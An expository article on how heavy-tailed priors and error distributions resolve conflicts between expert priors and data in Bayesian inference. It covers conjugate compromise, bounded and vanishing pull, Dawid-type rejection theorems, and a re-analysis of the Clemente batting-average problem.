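# Heavy-tailed priors and how Bayesian inference resolves conflict between experts and data

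## What it means for a prior and the data to conflict

Bayesian inference combines a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what people believed about an unknown quantity beforehand, with the evidence in the data to produce a new distribution. The exact shapes of the distributions matter little when the prior and the data roughly agree, but when they support very different values, the result depends on the distributions' tails, meaning how quickly each one thins out far from its centre. If both are normal distributions, the result falls between the two, often at a value that nobody had reason to believe. Distributions with heavier tails thin out more slowly, and an analyst can use them to make the result follow one source over the other when the two conflict.

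### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The belief before the data is the prior. The likelihood is the support that the data give to each possible value: how probable those data would be if that value were the true one. The posterior is the belief after combining the two. Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Knowledge Elicitation*, write the rule that connects them as

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y),

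where θ is the unknown quantity and y the data. The denominator does not involve θ and only rescales the result, so the posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, value by value.

*Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (Evans and Moshonov, 2006) gives a small example. Each trial succeeds with unknown probability θ, and the prior for θ is a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 20. Its density is proportional to θ⁴(1−θ)¹⁹ on the interval from 0 to 1, and its mean is 0.20. Ten trials then produce one success, so the likelihood is proportional to θ(1−θ)⁹ and peaks at 0.1. The posterior is proportional to the product of the two, θ⁵(1−θ)²⁸, which is a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 29 and a mean of 0.17. In effect, the prior adds 5 imaginary successes and 20 imaginary failures to the data. A prior is called conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, and analysts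 like conjugate priors because updating them takes one line of arithmetic.

Suppose the ten trials bring nine successes. The likelihood peaks at 0.9, and the same arithmetic gives a beta posterior with parameters 14 and 21 and a mean of 0.40. Neither the prior nor the data gives that value much support. The prior put only about a 1.3% chance on anything above 0.4, and if θ really were 0.4, nine or more successes in ten trials would occur about once in 600 attempts. Yet the posterior is about as narrow as the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.082 compared with 0.078. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) identifies this as a general weakness of conjugate models. They hide the conflict by averaging the prior and the data, and the small spread of the posterior then gives a false sense of certainty.

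### Priors that come from experts

An elicited prior is a distribution fitted to numbers that experts state, usually a best guess and a range. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes SHELF, one of the leading protocols for eliciting such priors. Each expert first gives a lower and an upper bound outside which the true value would be very surprising. The expert then gives the median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Software fits several standard families of distribution to these judgements and keeps the one that fits best. The outer bounds have almost no effect on the fit, so how fast the curve falls beyond them depends on which family best matches the median and quartiles.

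Conflicts with such priors should not be surprising. O'Hagan reports studies in which people gave ranges they were 95% certain contained the true value, but perhaps as few as 65% of the ranges did. He adds that the researchers may have picked quantities with unexpected answers, which would make people's ranges look less reliable than they usually are.

Expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk are an awkward case. Data on such events are scarce and some may be unreliable, so the result depends heavily on the prior. If an incident record then implies a risk far from the experts' estimates, the tails the analyst chose, perhaps for convenience, will largely determine the answer.

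### Scales and tails

The theory studies what happens as the distance between two sources of information grows without limit. Probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and the rate of an event cannot fall below zero, so analysts often work with the log-odds of a probability, log(p/(1−p)), and the logarithm of a rate, both of which can take any real value. These scales also make large relative differences between small values easier to see. Probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 differ by a factor of 100 but by less than 0.01 in absolute terms, while their log-odds are −4.6 and −9.2.

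*On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) compares models for count data in which an unexplained factor multiplies the rate of events. On the log scale, this factor becomes an added term, so it acts like a location parameter, which shifts a distribution along its axis without changing its shape. The theory of conflict is most complete for location parameters. For small counts, the resemblance to a location parameter is only approximate.

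The tails of a distribution are its outer parts, far from the bulk of the probability. They are light if the density falls at least as fast as an exponential and heavy if it falls more slowly, for example as a power of the distance. For distributions with a scale of one unit, moving from 5 to 10 units from the center reduces the normal density by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, the Laplace density by about 150, and the Cauchy density by less than four. The Laplace, or double exponential, distribution has exactly exponential tails. The Cauchy is the Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom. Student-t distributions are bell-shaped with power-law tails, which are heavier when there are fewer degrees of freedom. With d degrees of freedom, the density far from the center falls in proportion to one over the distance raised to the power d+1. O'Hagan named this power credence in 1990.

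Whether a tail is heavy depends on the scale. A normal prior on a log-rate has light tails on that scale, but the same prior expressed as a distribution for the rate has an upper tail that falls more slowly than any exponential.

Andrade and O'Hagan (2006) explain in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* that a source's variance normally indicates how much weight it gets when combined with others. When sources conflict, however, the relevant values lie far out in the tail of at least one of them, and each source's weight depends on how quickly its tails decay rather than on its variance.

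### A conflict in six numbers

In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) say that sources of information conflict when they suggest quite different plausible regions for the same quantity. A source may be the prior or a single observation. For example, in the observations 1.5, 2.6, 0.3, 0.9, 2.2 and 25.5, the last suggests a much higher value than the other five.

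Suppose each of the six observations is the unknown θ plus a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the prior is nearly flat. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on their average, 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.41. 95% of its probability lies between 4.7 and 6.3, a range that contains none of the observations. Five of them lie between 0.3 and 2.6, with an average of 1.5, and the sixth is 20 units above the posterior's centre.

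The normal curve produces this result because its log density falls with the square of the distance from its centre. At θ = 1.5, in the middle of the first five values, the squared distances to all six observations add up to 579.5, nearly all of it from the observation at 25.5. At θ = 5.5 they add up to 483.5. Half the difference is 48, so the posterior density is e⁴⁸ times higher at 5.5 than at 1.5, a factor of about 7 × 10²⁰. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, explains the conflict between a normal prior and a normal likelihood in the same way. Each has its peak deep in the other's tail, and both tails fall so fast that the posterior concentrates between the peaks, in a region consistent with neither source.

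Gagnon also distinguishes two ways an expert's prior can conflict with the data. In one example, the prior is centred on 0 and the data indicate a value of 2. With the error scale set to 1, the prior has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the expert was moderately confident but centred the prior in the wrong place. In the other example, the data indicate 0.5, which is much nearer the prior's centre, but the prior has a standard deviation of only 0.07. The conflict here arises mainly because the expert was overconfident, and a heavy-tailed prior that works for a misplaced centre may not work for a spread that is too small.

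### Imprecision and wrong data models

Evans and Moshonov point out that a prior and the data may not conflict even when the likelihood peaks in the prior's tail, because the likelihood may be wide enough to overlap the prior. They therefore ask how surprising the data are under the distribution that the prior predicts for them. For a normal prior and normal data, the measure is the distance between the prior mean and the observed mean, divided by the square root of the prior variance plus the squared standard error. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and the observed mean is 3 units from the prior mean. If the standard error is 3, a discrepancy at least this large has a probability of 0.34, so there is no conflict to resolve. If the standard error is 0.1, the probability is 0.003. In the beta example, the prior gives a probability of 0.74 to a result at least as unexpected as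 one success in ten, and 0.00012 to a result at least as unexpected as nine successes in ten.

A vague expert can therefore hardly conflict with any data. As the prior widens, the test flags fewer results as conflicts, and with a uniform prior on a success probability, it never flags any number of successes. Vagueness and conflict both call for caution, but while vagueness widens the posterior, a conflict between two normal sources does not, because the posterior variance doesn't depend on how far apart they are.

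A wrong data model is a separate fault from a prior-data conflict. Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, explain that under a wrong model no value of the parameter fits the data well, whereas in a prior-data conflict some values fit well but the prior puts its mass in the tails of the likelihood. The beta example is a true conflict because nine successes in ten trials are quite ordinary if θ is 0.9. Fifty successes in a row followed by fifty failures in a row would be implausible under any constant θ, so no change of prior would help. Evans and Moshonov note that fixing a wrong model requires a new one, while enough data will overwhelm a misplaced prior. With the same beta prior, 90 successes in 100 trials would move the posterior mean to 0.76, and 900 in 1,000 would move it to 0.88.

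The six observations are hard to classify under this distinction, since no θ makes all six plausible if the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. By Nott and colleagues' criterion, the data model has failed. By O'Hagan and Pericchi's definition, this is still a conflict, because a single observation can count as a source. The label makes little difference in practice, because giving the errors heavier tails is itself a change of data model.

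Some statisticians object to checking for prior-data conflict. They argue that if a prior honestly states what an investigator believes, surprising data need not make her abandon it. Evans and Moshonov accept this but reply that other people will use the analysis, and they should at least know that a conflict exists and how it affected the result. This reply seems right for elicited priors, because the person who holds the belief is rarely the one who acts on the posterior.

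### Four ways a conflict can end

Take a prior centred on 0 and a single observation at 10, both with a scale of 1, and change only the tails.

| Prior | Distribution of the observation | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Cauchy | Normal | One peak near 9.8: the prior is all but gone |
| Normal | Cauchy | One peak near 0.2: the observation is all but gone |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | Two peaks, near 0.1 and 9.9 |
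| Normal | Normal | One peak at 5 |

In the two cases that combine a normal with a Cauchy, the posterior stays close to the normal source, which has the lighter tails. The Cauchy source has a small influence that shrinks as the gap between them grows. In the limit, the posterior becomes what it would be without the Cauchy source, which statisticians call rejection. Formal conditions on the tails determine exactly when this happens.

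With two Cauchy distributions, the posterior has a separate peak near each candidate value, and its density at 5 is only about a seventh of its height at either peak. The posterior mean is still 5, as with two normals. A reader who saw only the mean could not tell a posterior concentrated around 5 from one in which 5 is the least likely value between the two sources.

The right way to resolve the conflict depends on which source deserves trust. Gagnon favors discarding the prior, which he admits rests on the strong assumption that the data model is sound and the data are reliable. Experts may reasonably take the opposite view. In a SHELF session, the facilitator asks them to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. If they chose the range well, they should answer that the report is probably wrong. A posterior with two peaks suits an analyst who cannot tell which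 source is wrong. A posterior centered between the prior and the data makes sense if both sources are slightly off, but it is hard to defend if each source rules out the values in between.

### How the idea developed

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti made the founding observation in 1961. As *Sub-Cauchy Sampling* (2026) summarises it, the more extreme an observation is under a heavy-tailed model, the less it contributes to the posterior mean and variance. Dennis Lindley took this up in 1968 and suggested replacing normal distributions with heavy-tailed ones to protect against outliers. Philip Dawid developed the suggestion into a theory in 1973, giving conditions on the prior and the data distribution under which the posterior for a location parameter rejects a distant outlier. The same reasoning, with the roles of the prior and the data distribution exchanged, shows when the data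 displace the prior. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan published conditions that Andrade and O'Hagan describe as easier to check.

In 2012 O'Hagan and Pericchi reviewed fifty years of work. The proofs they found covered problems ranging from one observation and one location parameter to models with many location and scale parameters, but they judged that these results fell far short of the complexity of models in routine use. Gagnon has since extended the theory to conflicting priors in regression. In 2026 Pia and Vanhatalo showed that models for counts can reject an absurdly large count but still fail when the error is in an explanatory variable. As that variable's recorded value grows without limit, the posterior for its coefficient concentrates at zero.

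## Compromise, bounded pull and vanishing pull

### Two normal sources

Suppose an expert's prior for θ is normal with mean μ and variance τ², and one observation x equals θ plus a normal error with variance σ². The posterior density is then proportional to the product of two normal curves:

exp(−(θ−μ)²/2τ²) × exp(−(x−θ)²/2σ²).

The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is normal too. Completing the square gives its mean:

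posterior mean = (μ/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²).

Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance the precision. The posterior mean is therefore an average of the prior mean and the observation, with each weighted by its precision. Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, use this average to estimate the effects of many schools or teachers at once. Rearranging it shows how far the result lies from the data:

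posterior mean = x − [σ²/(σ²+τ²)] × (x − μ).

The amount subtracted from x is the influence of the prior, or its pull. With two normal sources, the pull is a fixed fraction of the conflict, and that fraction depends only on the two variances. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a conflict of 2 produces a pull of 1 and a conflict of 100 produces a pull of 50. An expert who misses by 100 standard deviations therefore gets the same weight as one who misses by 2.

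### Tweedie's formula

A more general formula covers any prior, as long as the error in the data is normal. It uses the marginal density m(x), the prior's prediction for the observation, which Evans and Moshonov used to check for conflict. If φ is the normal density of the error and p is the prior density, then

m(x) = ∫ φ(x−θ) p(θ) dθ.

Bhadra and Polson (2026), in *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation*, give a short proof. The slope of the normal curve φ(x−θ) at x is its height multiplied by (θ−x)/σ². Differentiating m(x) therefore puts the factor (θ−x)/σ² inside the integral. Dividing by m(x) turns φ(x−θ)p(θ) into the posterior density, so the integral becomes the posterior average of (θ−x)/σ². In other words, the slope of log m at x equals the posterior mean minus x, divided by σ². Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula:

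posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log m at x).

*Tweedie Calculus* (2026) describes the second term as a correction that moves the observation towards regions of higher marginal density, which are the values that the prior made more likely. Herbert Robbins credited the formula to Maurice Tweedie in 1956, although *Polynomial Log-Marginals and Tweedie's Formula* (Datta and Polson, 2025) mentions a chain of references that goes back to 1926.

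The slope of log m also equals the posterior average of the slope of the log prior density. When x is far from the prior's centre and the prior's tail is heavy enough for the posterior to follow x, this average depends on how steeply the log prior density falls near x. The pull is then the error variance multiplied by that steepness.

### Three kinds of influence

With a normal prior, m is a normal density with variance σ²+τ². Its logarithm is quadratic, with slope −(x−μ)/(σ²+τ²) at x, so Tweedie's formula gives back the weighted average. The pull grows linearly with the conflict, without limit. Datta and Polson prove that log m can be quadratic only if the prior is normal, so only normal priors produce a pull that stays proportional to the conflict.

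A double exponential prior centred at 0 has density (c/2)e^(−c|θ|), so its logarithm falls at the same rate c everywhere on both sides. Averaging that slope over the posterior gives, for an error variance of 1,

posterior mean = x − c × [P(θ>0 | x) − P(θ<0 | x)].

When x is near 0, the two probabilities almost cancel and the pull is small. As x grows, the posterior becomes nearly certain that θ is positive, the bracket approaches 1, and the pull levels off at c. *Posterior moments and quantiles for the normal location model with Laplace prior* (De Luca, Magnus and Peracchi, 2019) derives an equivalent expression and confirms that it agrees with one published by Pericchi and Smith in 1992.

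A Student-t prior with d degrees of freedom curves much like a normal near its centre, so the pull rises at first. Far out, the slope of its log density is close to −(d+1)/x, so the pull is about (d+1)σ²/x, where d+1 is O'Hagan's credence, and fades to zero. For a Cauchy prior the pull is about 2σ²/x, and Cook (2010), in *Asymptotic results for Normal-Cauchy model*, proves that it vanishes at least as fast as 1/x. Bhadra and Polson obtain the same 2σ²/x for the horseshoe, which has tails close to the Cauchy's but a sharp spike at its centre, so the shape of the centre evidently doesn't affect how the pull fades.

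Pericchi and Smith's 1992 paper covered both the double exponential and the Student-t, as Choy and Smith (1997) recount in *On Robust Analysis of a Normal Location Parameter*. In 1995 Pericchi and Sansó published a more general result for priors and likelihoods whose influence is bounded but does not vanish. De Luca and colleagues describe this result as closely related to Dawid's 1973 theorem on rejection.

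### One expert, three priors

Suppose an expert gives a median of 0 and quartiles of −0.67 and 0.67. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 fits these judgements exactly, as do a double exponential with c = 1.03 and a Cauchy with a scale of 0.67. The table shows how far each prior pulls the posterior mean away from a single observation with an error standard deviation of 1.

| Distance of the observation from the prior's centre | Normal | Double exponential | Cauchy |
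|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.03 | 0.10 |

At a distance of 1, the choice of prior hardly matters, though the two heavier-tailed priors pull slightly more than the normal. The Cauchy's pull peaks at about 0.94 when the observation is 2.4 units away, and declines at greater distances.

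If the observation is 6, the posterior mean is 3.00 (standard deviation 0.71) with the normal prior, 4.97 (1.00) with the double exponential and 5.64 (1.04) with the Cauchy. The normal prior gives the narrowest posterior and the mean furthest from the observation. Its 95% posterior interval, 1.6 to 4.4, excludes both the expert's best guess and the observation.

The expert's judgements don't favour any one of these answers over the others, because all three priors have the same median and quartiles. The priors differ over values the expert was never asked to consider. The probability that θ is more than 6 units from the centre, in either direction, is about two in a billion under the normal prior, 0.2% under the double exponential and 7% under the Cauchy. An expert might well find both the normal and the Cauchy figures absurd.

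More data reduce the pull of all three priors. When ten observations average 6, their mean has an error variance of 0.1, and the pulls fall to 0.55, 0.10 and 0.03. It takes far more data to make the normal prior's pull small than it does for the other two.

An analyst who wants a posterior mean of 5.64 instead of 3 could keep the normal prior and widen it to a standard deviation of 3.9. Its quartiles would then lie at −2.7 and 2.7, four times as far out as the expert's. The wider prior would also have little effect when there is no conflict. With an observation of 1, its pull would be 0.06, compared with 0.50 for the original normal and 0.56 for the Cauchy. Unlike a heavy-tailed prior, which discards the expert's information only when the observation is far away, a widened normal prior discards it wherever the observation falls.

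### What a bounded pull protects against

Bhadra and Polson argue that a heavy-tailed prior also limits the damage from a corrupted observation. They write that the error can move an estimate based on a normal prior arbitrarily far, but can move the horseshoe estimate by at most a fixed amount. Their theorem doesn't support this, because it limits the distance between the estimate and the observation, so a large error in the observation also produces a large error in the estimate.

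Heavy tails on the prior protect against a bad prior but make the result more vulnerable to bad data. Suppose the correct reading was 0 and a recording error turned it into 20. With the matched priors, the error moves the posterior mean from 0 to 10 under the normal, to 19.0 under the double exponential and to 19.9 under the Cauchy.

Protection against bad data requires heavy tails on the data distribution instead. Datta and Polson give a counterpart to Tweedie's formula for this case. With a normal prior and any error distribution, the posterior mean equals μ minus τ² times the slope of log m at x. If the errors have power-law tails, that slope approaches zero as x moves far from μ, and the posterior mean returns to the prior mean.

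### The Clemente problem

Baseball provides a test in which the right answers later became known. Early in the 1970 season, the statistician Carl Morris recorded the batting averages (hits divided by times at bat) of the 18 players who had batted exactly 45 times. He wanted to predict each player's average over the rest of the season. Roberto Clemente had the best start, with 18 hits and an average of .400, and he hit .346 over the remainder.

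Efron (2010), in *The Future of Indirect Evidence*, uses these data to explain James–Stein estimation, which moves every player's average the same fraction of the way towards the group average of .265. This cut the total squared error to less than a third of that of the raw averages. But it predicted only .294 for Clemente, who was known to be an unusually good hitter. A low total error can hide a poor estimate for an exceptional case, which Efron called the Clemente problem. In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to comments on the paper, he suggests that if the 18 cases were drugs, pulling the best one down so far might seem less desirable.

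Pericchi and Perez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, tested whether heavier tails would help. Their prior describes how skill varies among the players, and they estimated its centre and spread from the 18 early averages, not from an expert. They transformed the averages so that the errors were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1. On that scale the normal prior has a variance of 0.26 and pulls every player's average 79% of the way to the centre. They then replaced it with a double exponential and a Cauchy that have the same quartiles.

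| Method | Prediction for Clemente | Mean squared error for all 18 players (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw early average | .400 | 4.18 |
| Group average for everyone | .265 | 1.35 |
| Normal prior | .290 | 1.20 |
| Double exponential prior | .304 | 1.19 |
| Cauchy prior | .314 | 1.14 |

The Cauchy prior's error is 5% lower than the normal's, and the double exponential's is about 1% lower. Pericchi and Perez also calculated 80% prediction intervals for Clemente's later average. The interval from the Cauchy prior contains .346, but the other two do not.

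For Clemente, the normal prior was no better than no prior. His raw average was 54 points (thousandths) above his later one, and the normal prediction was 56 points below it. This is consistent with a result in Hull and Kolesár, who show that moving an estimate towards the group mean increases its expected squared error if the true value is more than √(2 + σ²/τ²) prior standard deviations from that mean. In the baseball data the threshold is 2.4 prior standard deviations, and Clemente's later average is almost exactly that far from the mean.

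However, the conflict in this example is mild, because Clemente's early average is only 2.0 standard errors from the centre on the transformed scale. The study therefore cannot show what happens once a Cauchy prior's pull has faded. Under all three priors, the predicted average was still much lower than the one he achieved.

In Pericchi and Perez's predictions, the Cauchy prior's advantage over the normal also comes entirely from Clemente. For the other 17 players together, the Cauchy prior's squared error is about 6% higher than the normal's. Thurman Munson started at .178 and hit .316 afterwards, but the Cauchy prior lowered his prediction from .245 to .238. Jay Johnstone started at .333 and then hit .222, but his prediction rose from .277 to .282. A prior that gives more weight to extreme results also gives more weight to misleading ones, such as these two early averages.

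Pericchi and Perez also fitted models that treat the prior's centre and spread as unknown. The one with the lowest total error of all, 1.11 thousandths, combines a Cauchy prior with a heavy-tailed prior for its scale. Yet it predicts .291 for Clemente, almost the same as the original normal model. Its advantage over that model must therefore come almost entirely from the other players, so a low total error is again weak evidence that the Clemente problem is solved.

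The normal prior does slightly better than the Cauchy on WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation, two standard scores for choosing between models. Both estimate how well a model would predict new data of the kind used to fit it, and lower values are better. The normal prior scores 52.1 on WAIC and 52.3 on cross-validation, and the Cauchy scores 52.5 and 53.9, with standard errors of more than 3. Pericchi and Perez conclude that the scores did badly, because the models with better scores predicted the rest of the season less well. A more cautious reading is that 18 early averages contain too little information about the tails to separate the models.

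The dataset is hardly a fresh test either. *Heavy tailed priors* (2011) lists six earlier re-analyses of it, including one by Pericchi and Perez from 2010, and everyone working on the problem already knew how Clemente's season had ended. The study shows that heavier tails can improve the estimate for an exceptional case without raising the total error, but one season with 18 players is too little data to show how often this happens.

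### Why a wider normal prior does not solve it

Pericchi and Perez point out that widening the normal prior reduces the pull on every player by the same proportion, including those who are not exceptional. To predict .314 for Clemente, as the Cauchy does, the normal prior would need about 2.4 times its original variance. It would then pull each player 61% of the way to the centre instead of 79%. Across all 18 players, this raises the mean squared error to about 1.37 thousandths, which is 15% more than with the original normal prior and slightly worse than predicting the group average for everyone.

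An analyst who believes the normal prior can still arrive at the Cauchy prior's estimate by weighting errors differently. The posterior mean minimises expected squared error. Pericchi and Perez show that if the analyst multiplies each squared error by the ratio of the Cauchy density to the normal density at the true value, the best estimate under the normal prior becomes the Cauchy prior's posterior mean. The ratio is large far from the centre, so errors about exceptional cases count more. The prediction of .314 could therefore come from someone who thinks exceptional players are fairly common, or from someone who thinks they are rare but cares more about misjudging them. The two people would still report different probabilities for how good Clemente was.

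Heavier tails are not always an improvement, even with many similar cases. Hull and Kolesár compared a normal prior with one whose shape they estimated from the data, using results from 172 elementary and 90 middle school grades in North Carolina. The two priors gave estimates with a correlation above 0.99. For the elementary schools with the lowest results, the estimated prior pulled the estimates somewhat harder than the normal did, because its lower tail was thinner. Having so many schools provided some evidence about the shape of the prior. An expert's prior for a single quantity lacks such evidence, so a conflict may be the first sign that its tails were wrong.

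## When one source is rejected outright

A Cauchy prior has less effect on the posterior mean as its conflict with the data grows, but the mean alone doesn't show whether the posterior has two separate peaks. Philip Dawid's 1973 theorem covers the whole posterior distribution and gives conditions under which the posterior rejects a source far enough from the rest.

### Dawid's three conditions

Suppose an observation x equals the unknown θ plus an error. The error has density f and the prior for θ has density p, so the posterior density is proportional to f(x−θ)p(θ). Dawid asked what properties f and p must have for the posterior to return to the prior as x tends to infinity. Andrade and O'Hagan restate his answer as follows.

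The tail of the error density must become locally flat. For any fixed distance h,

f(x+h)/f(x) → 1 as x → ∞.

The density still falls towards zero, but it hardly changes over a stretch of fixed length.

The tail may also rise only by a limited factor. There must be a point B and a fixed number M such that f(y′) < M f(y) whenever y′ > y > B, so the density can fluctuate beyond B but never reach M times a value it took earlier in that range.

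Finally, the prior's tails must be thin enough compared with those of the error. Let k(θ) be the largest value that the ratio f(y−θ)/f(y) reaches at any y. The condition is

∫ k(θ) p(θ) dθ < ∞.

For Cauchy errors, k(θ) grows like θ² when θ is large, so the prior must have finite variance. Normal and double exponential priors do, but a Cauchy prior does not.

### Why the observation drops out

Dividing the top and bottom of Bayes' rule by f(x) changes nothing, but it shows what happens as x grows:

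p(θ | x) = [f(x−θ)/f(x)] p(θ) / ∫ [f(x−t)/f(x)] p(t) dt.

The observation now enters only through the ratio in square brackets. With Cauchy errors and θ = 2, this ratio is 1.55 when x is 10, 1.04 when x is 100 and 1.004 when x is 1,000. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 98, so an observation of 100 gives almost no reason to prefer θ = 2 to θ = 0. Because of local flatness, the ratio approaches 1 for every fixed θ as x grows, so the numerator approaches p(θ).

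The denominator needs more care, because the integral includes values of t close to x, where the ratio is huge. The other two conditions bound the ratio. For negative t, the point x−t lies further out than x, and the ratio stays below M because the tail does not rise again. For positive t, the ratio never exceeds k(t). Since the area under k(t)p(t) is finite, no lump of probability can shift to ever larger values as x grows. The dominated convergence theorem then lets the limit pass inside the integral. The denominator tends to the total area under the prior, which is 1, and the posterior tends to p(θ).

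With normal errors of standard deviation 1, the same ratio at θ = 2 is e¹⁸, about 66 million, when x is 10. It keeps growing as x increases, so the observation always favours larger values of θ. Double exponential errors with rate c lie between the two cases. Their ratio is e^(cθ) however far away x is, so the limiting posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by e^(cθ). If the prior is normal with variance τ², this posterior is the same normal curve shifted by cτ². The observation therefore has a bounded pull on the prior, of the kind described in the previous section.

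### One large departure or two moderate ones

The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives a simple way to picture the difference between compromise and rejection. It is about selecting plans by imperfect scores, but the same geometry applies to any sum of two independent quantities, including an observation, which is the sum of θ and an error. If the observation lies 20 units from the prior's centre, then θ's deviation from that centre and the error must add up to 20, and the tails of their distributions determine the most likely split.

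If both densities are proportional to exp(−|z|^c), dividing the 20 units into θ and 20−θ has a log density of −(|θ|^c + |20−θ|^c), apart from a constant. With c = 2, the normal shape, the sum in parentheses is 100 + 100 = 200 for an even split and 400 for assigning all 20 units to one source, so the even split is e²⁰⁰ times more likely. With c = 1/2, the sum is 6.3 for an even split and 4.5 for assigning all 20 units to one source, so the even split is about six times less likely. With c = 1, the double exponential, the sum is 20 for every division between the two sources, so all are equally likely.

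*Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) connects rejection to subexponential distributions. A distribution is subexponential if a very large sum of independent draws from it is almost always due to one very large draw. All power-law tails are subexponential, and so are some tails that fall faster than any power, such as exp(−√x). When one source has a subexponential tail and the other's tail is much thinner, a large conflict almost certainly comes from a single large departure in the source with the heavier tail.

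### Swapping the two sources

The theorem as stated covers the case where the observation is rejected and the prior is kept. The opposite case follows from applying the theorem to the error, e = x − θ. The posterior density of e is proportional to f(e)p(x−e), which is the original formula with f and p exchanged. If the prior has the flat tail and the error density has the thin one, the posterior for the error approaches f. If f is also symmetric, the posterior for θ approaches a copy of f centred on x, which is the posterior a completely flat prior would give.

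*Bayesian surprise*, a short blog post, explains the same duality. A normal prior with Cauchy errors allows an observation to be far from θ but hardly allows θ to be far from 0, and a Cauchy prior with normal errors does the reverse. The table gives the results for a prior centred on 0 and an observation of 6, with all scales equal to 1.

| Prior | Error | Peaks of the posterior | Mean | Standard deviation |
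|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Normal | Cauchy | 0.34 | 0.35 | 1.03 |
| Cauchy | Normal | 5.66 | 5.65 | 1.03 |
| Cauchy | Cauchy | 0.17 and 5.83 | 3.00 | 3.16 |

In the normal–Cauchy case, the peak solves θ = 2(x−θ)/(1+(x−θ)²). For large x the right-hand side is close to 2/x, so the peak moves back towards zero as x grows. The Cauchy–normal case is the mirror image, so its peak falls short of x by the same amount.

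The posterior from two normals has 84% of its probability between 2 and 4, while the posterior from two Cauchys has the same mean but about 13% of its probability there. With two Cauchys of scale 1, the posterior has a single peak when the observation is no more than 2 units from the prior's centre, and two peaks when it is farther away. Its standard deviation is √(1 + x²/4), where x is the distance between the observation and the prior's centre. Of the four combinations, only this one always produces a wider posterior when the disagreement is larger.

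The mathematics doesn't show which source deserves belief. The same theorem, applied to the same two numbers, gives 0.35 or 5.65 depending on which source the analyst gives the Cauchy distribution. That choice is a claim about how often each source is badly wrong. Cauchy errors of scale 1 imply that about one reading in ten is off by more than 6 units, while normal errors imply about two readings in a billion. Choosing the tails after seeing the conflict amounts to choosing which source to believe. An analyst who knows the measuring process can judge which error rate is closer to the truth before the data arrive.

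### Later versions of the theorem

Dawid's condition on the prior is awkward to check because k(θ) is a maximum over all possible y. O'Hagan's 1979 version avoids that search by assuming a regular shape. The error density must be positive and continuous, it must fall steadily beyond some point on each side, and the slope of its logarithm must rise steadily towards zero in the upper tail. The slope for a Cauchy, for example, is −0.38 at 5 and −0.02 at 100. Under these assumptions k(θ) is at most a constant times 1/f(θ) for large θ, and it is enough to check that

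∫ p(θ)/f(θ) dθ < ∞.

The analyst now only has to compare the two densities with each other.

When both tails are powers, the comparison depends only on their two credences. If the prior has credence c and the error has credence ρ, the ratio p/f behaves like θ raised to the power ρ−c, and its integral is finite when c exceeds ρ by more than one. A Student-t prior with five degrees of freedom has credence 6 and Cauchy errors have credence 2, so the condition holds and the posterior rejects a sufficiently distant observation. Credences add across observations that agree, so a group of readings can outweigh a prior that would outweigh each of them alone.

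Andrade and O’Hagan widened the class of tails in 2006 with the theory of regular variation. A density varies regularly if multiplying the distance by λ eventually multiplies the density by a fixed power of λ:

f(λx)/f(x) → λ^(−ρ) as x → ∞.

For a Student-t with five degrees of freedom, ρ is 6, and doubling a large distance divides the density by about 64. The definition also covers tails that are a power multiplied by a function that changes more slowly, such as a logarithm. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that regular variation, together with O'Hagan's assumptions about shape and a gap in credence of more than one, implies all three of Dawid's conditions, so in practice there is only one limit to evaluate.

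Their version also allows a density to have different credences on the left and right, which matters when an expert's judgement is skewed. Suppose an expert's prior has credence 2 in its upper tail and 6 in its lower tail, and the errors have credence 4 on both sides. An observation far above the expert's range then overrides the prior, but one equally far below is rejected. This suits an expert who thinks a quantity could be much larger than the best guess but sees no way it could be much smaller. It would be a mistake if the prior were skewed only because of the distribution family the software happened to use.

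In 2007 Desgagné and Angers replaced the integral with a condition on the ratio of the two tails. Andrade and Omey later proved a similar result for subexponential errors. If p(x)/f(x) → 0 in both tails, then the ratio of the marginal density to the error density, m(x)/f(x), tends to 1. The posterior density at any fixed θ is f(x−θ)p(θ)/m(x), so it tends to p(θ), as in Dawid's proof. Andrade and Omey's theorem also covers tails such as exp(−√x), which cannot be graded by credence because they fall faster than any power.

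### Sufficient is not necessary

All these conditions are sufficient for rejection, but not all are necessary, as two Student-t distributions with similar degrees of freedom show. If the errors are Cauchy, with one degree of freedom, and the prior has 1.5, their credences are 2 and 2.5. The gap of 0.5 is too small to satisfy Dawid's condition or the versions by O'Hagan and by Andrade and O'Hagan. But p(x)/f(x) still falls to zero, in proportion to 1/√x, so the tail-ratio condition holds and the posterior rejects the observation.

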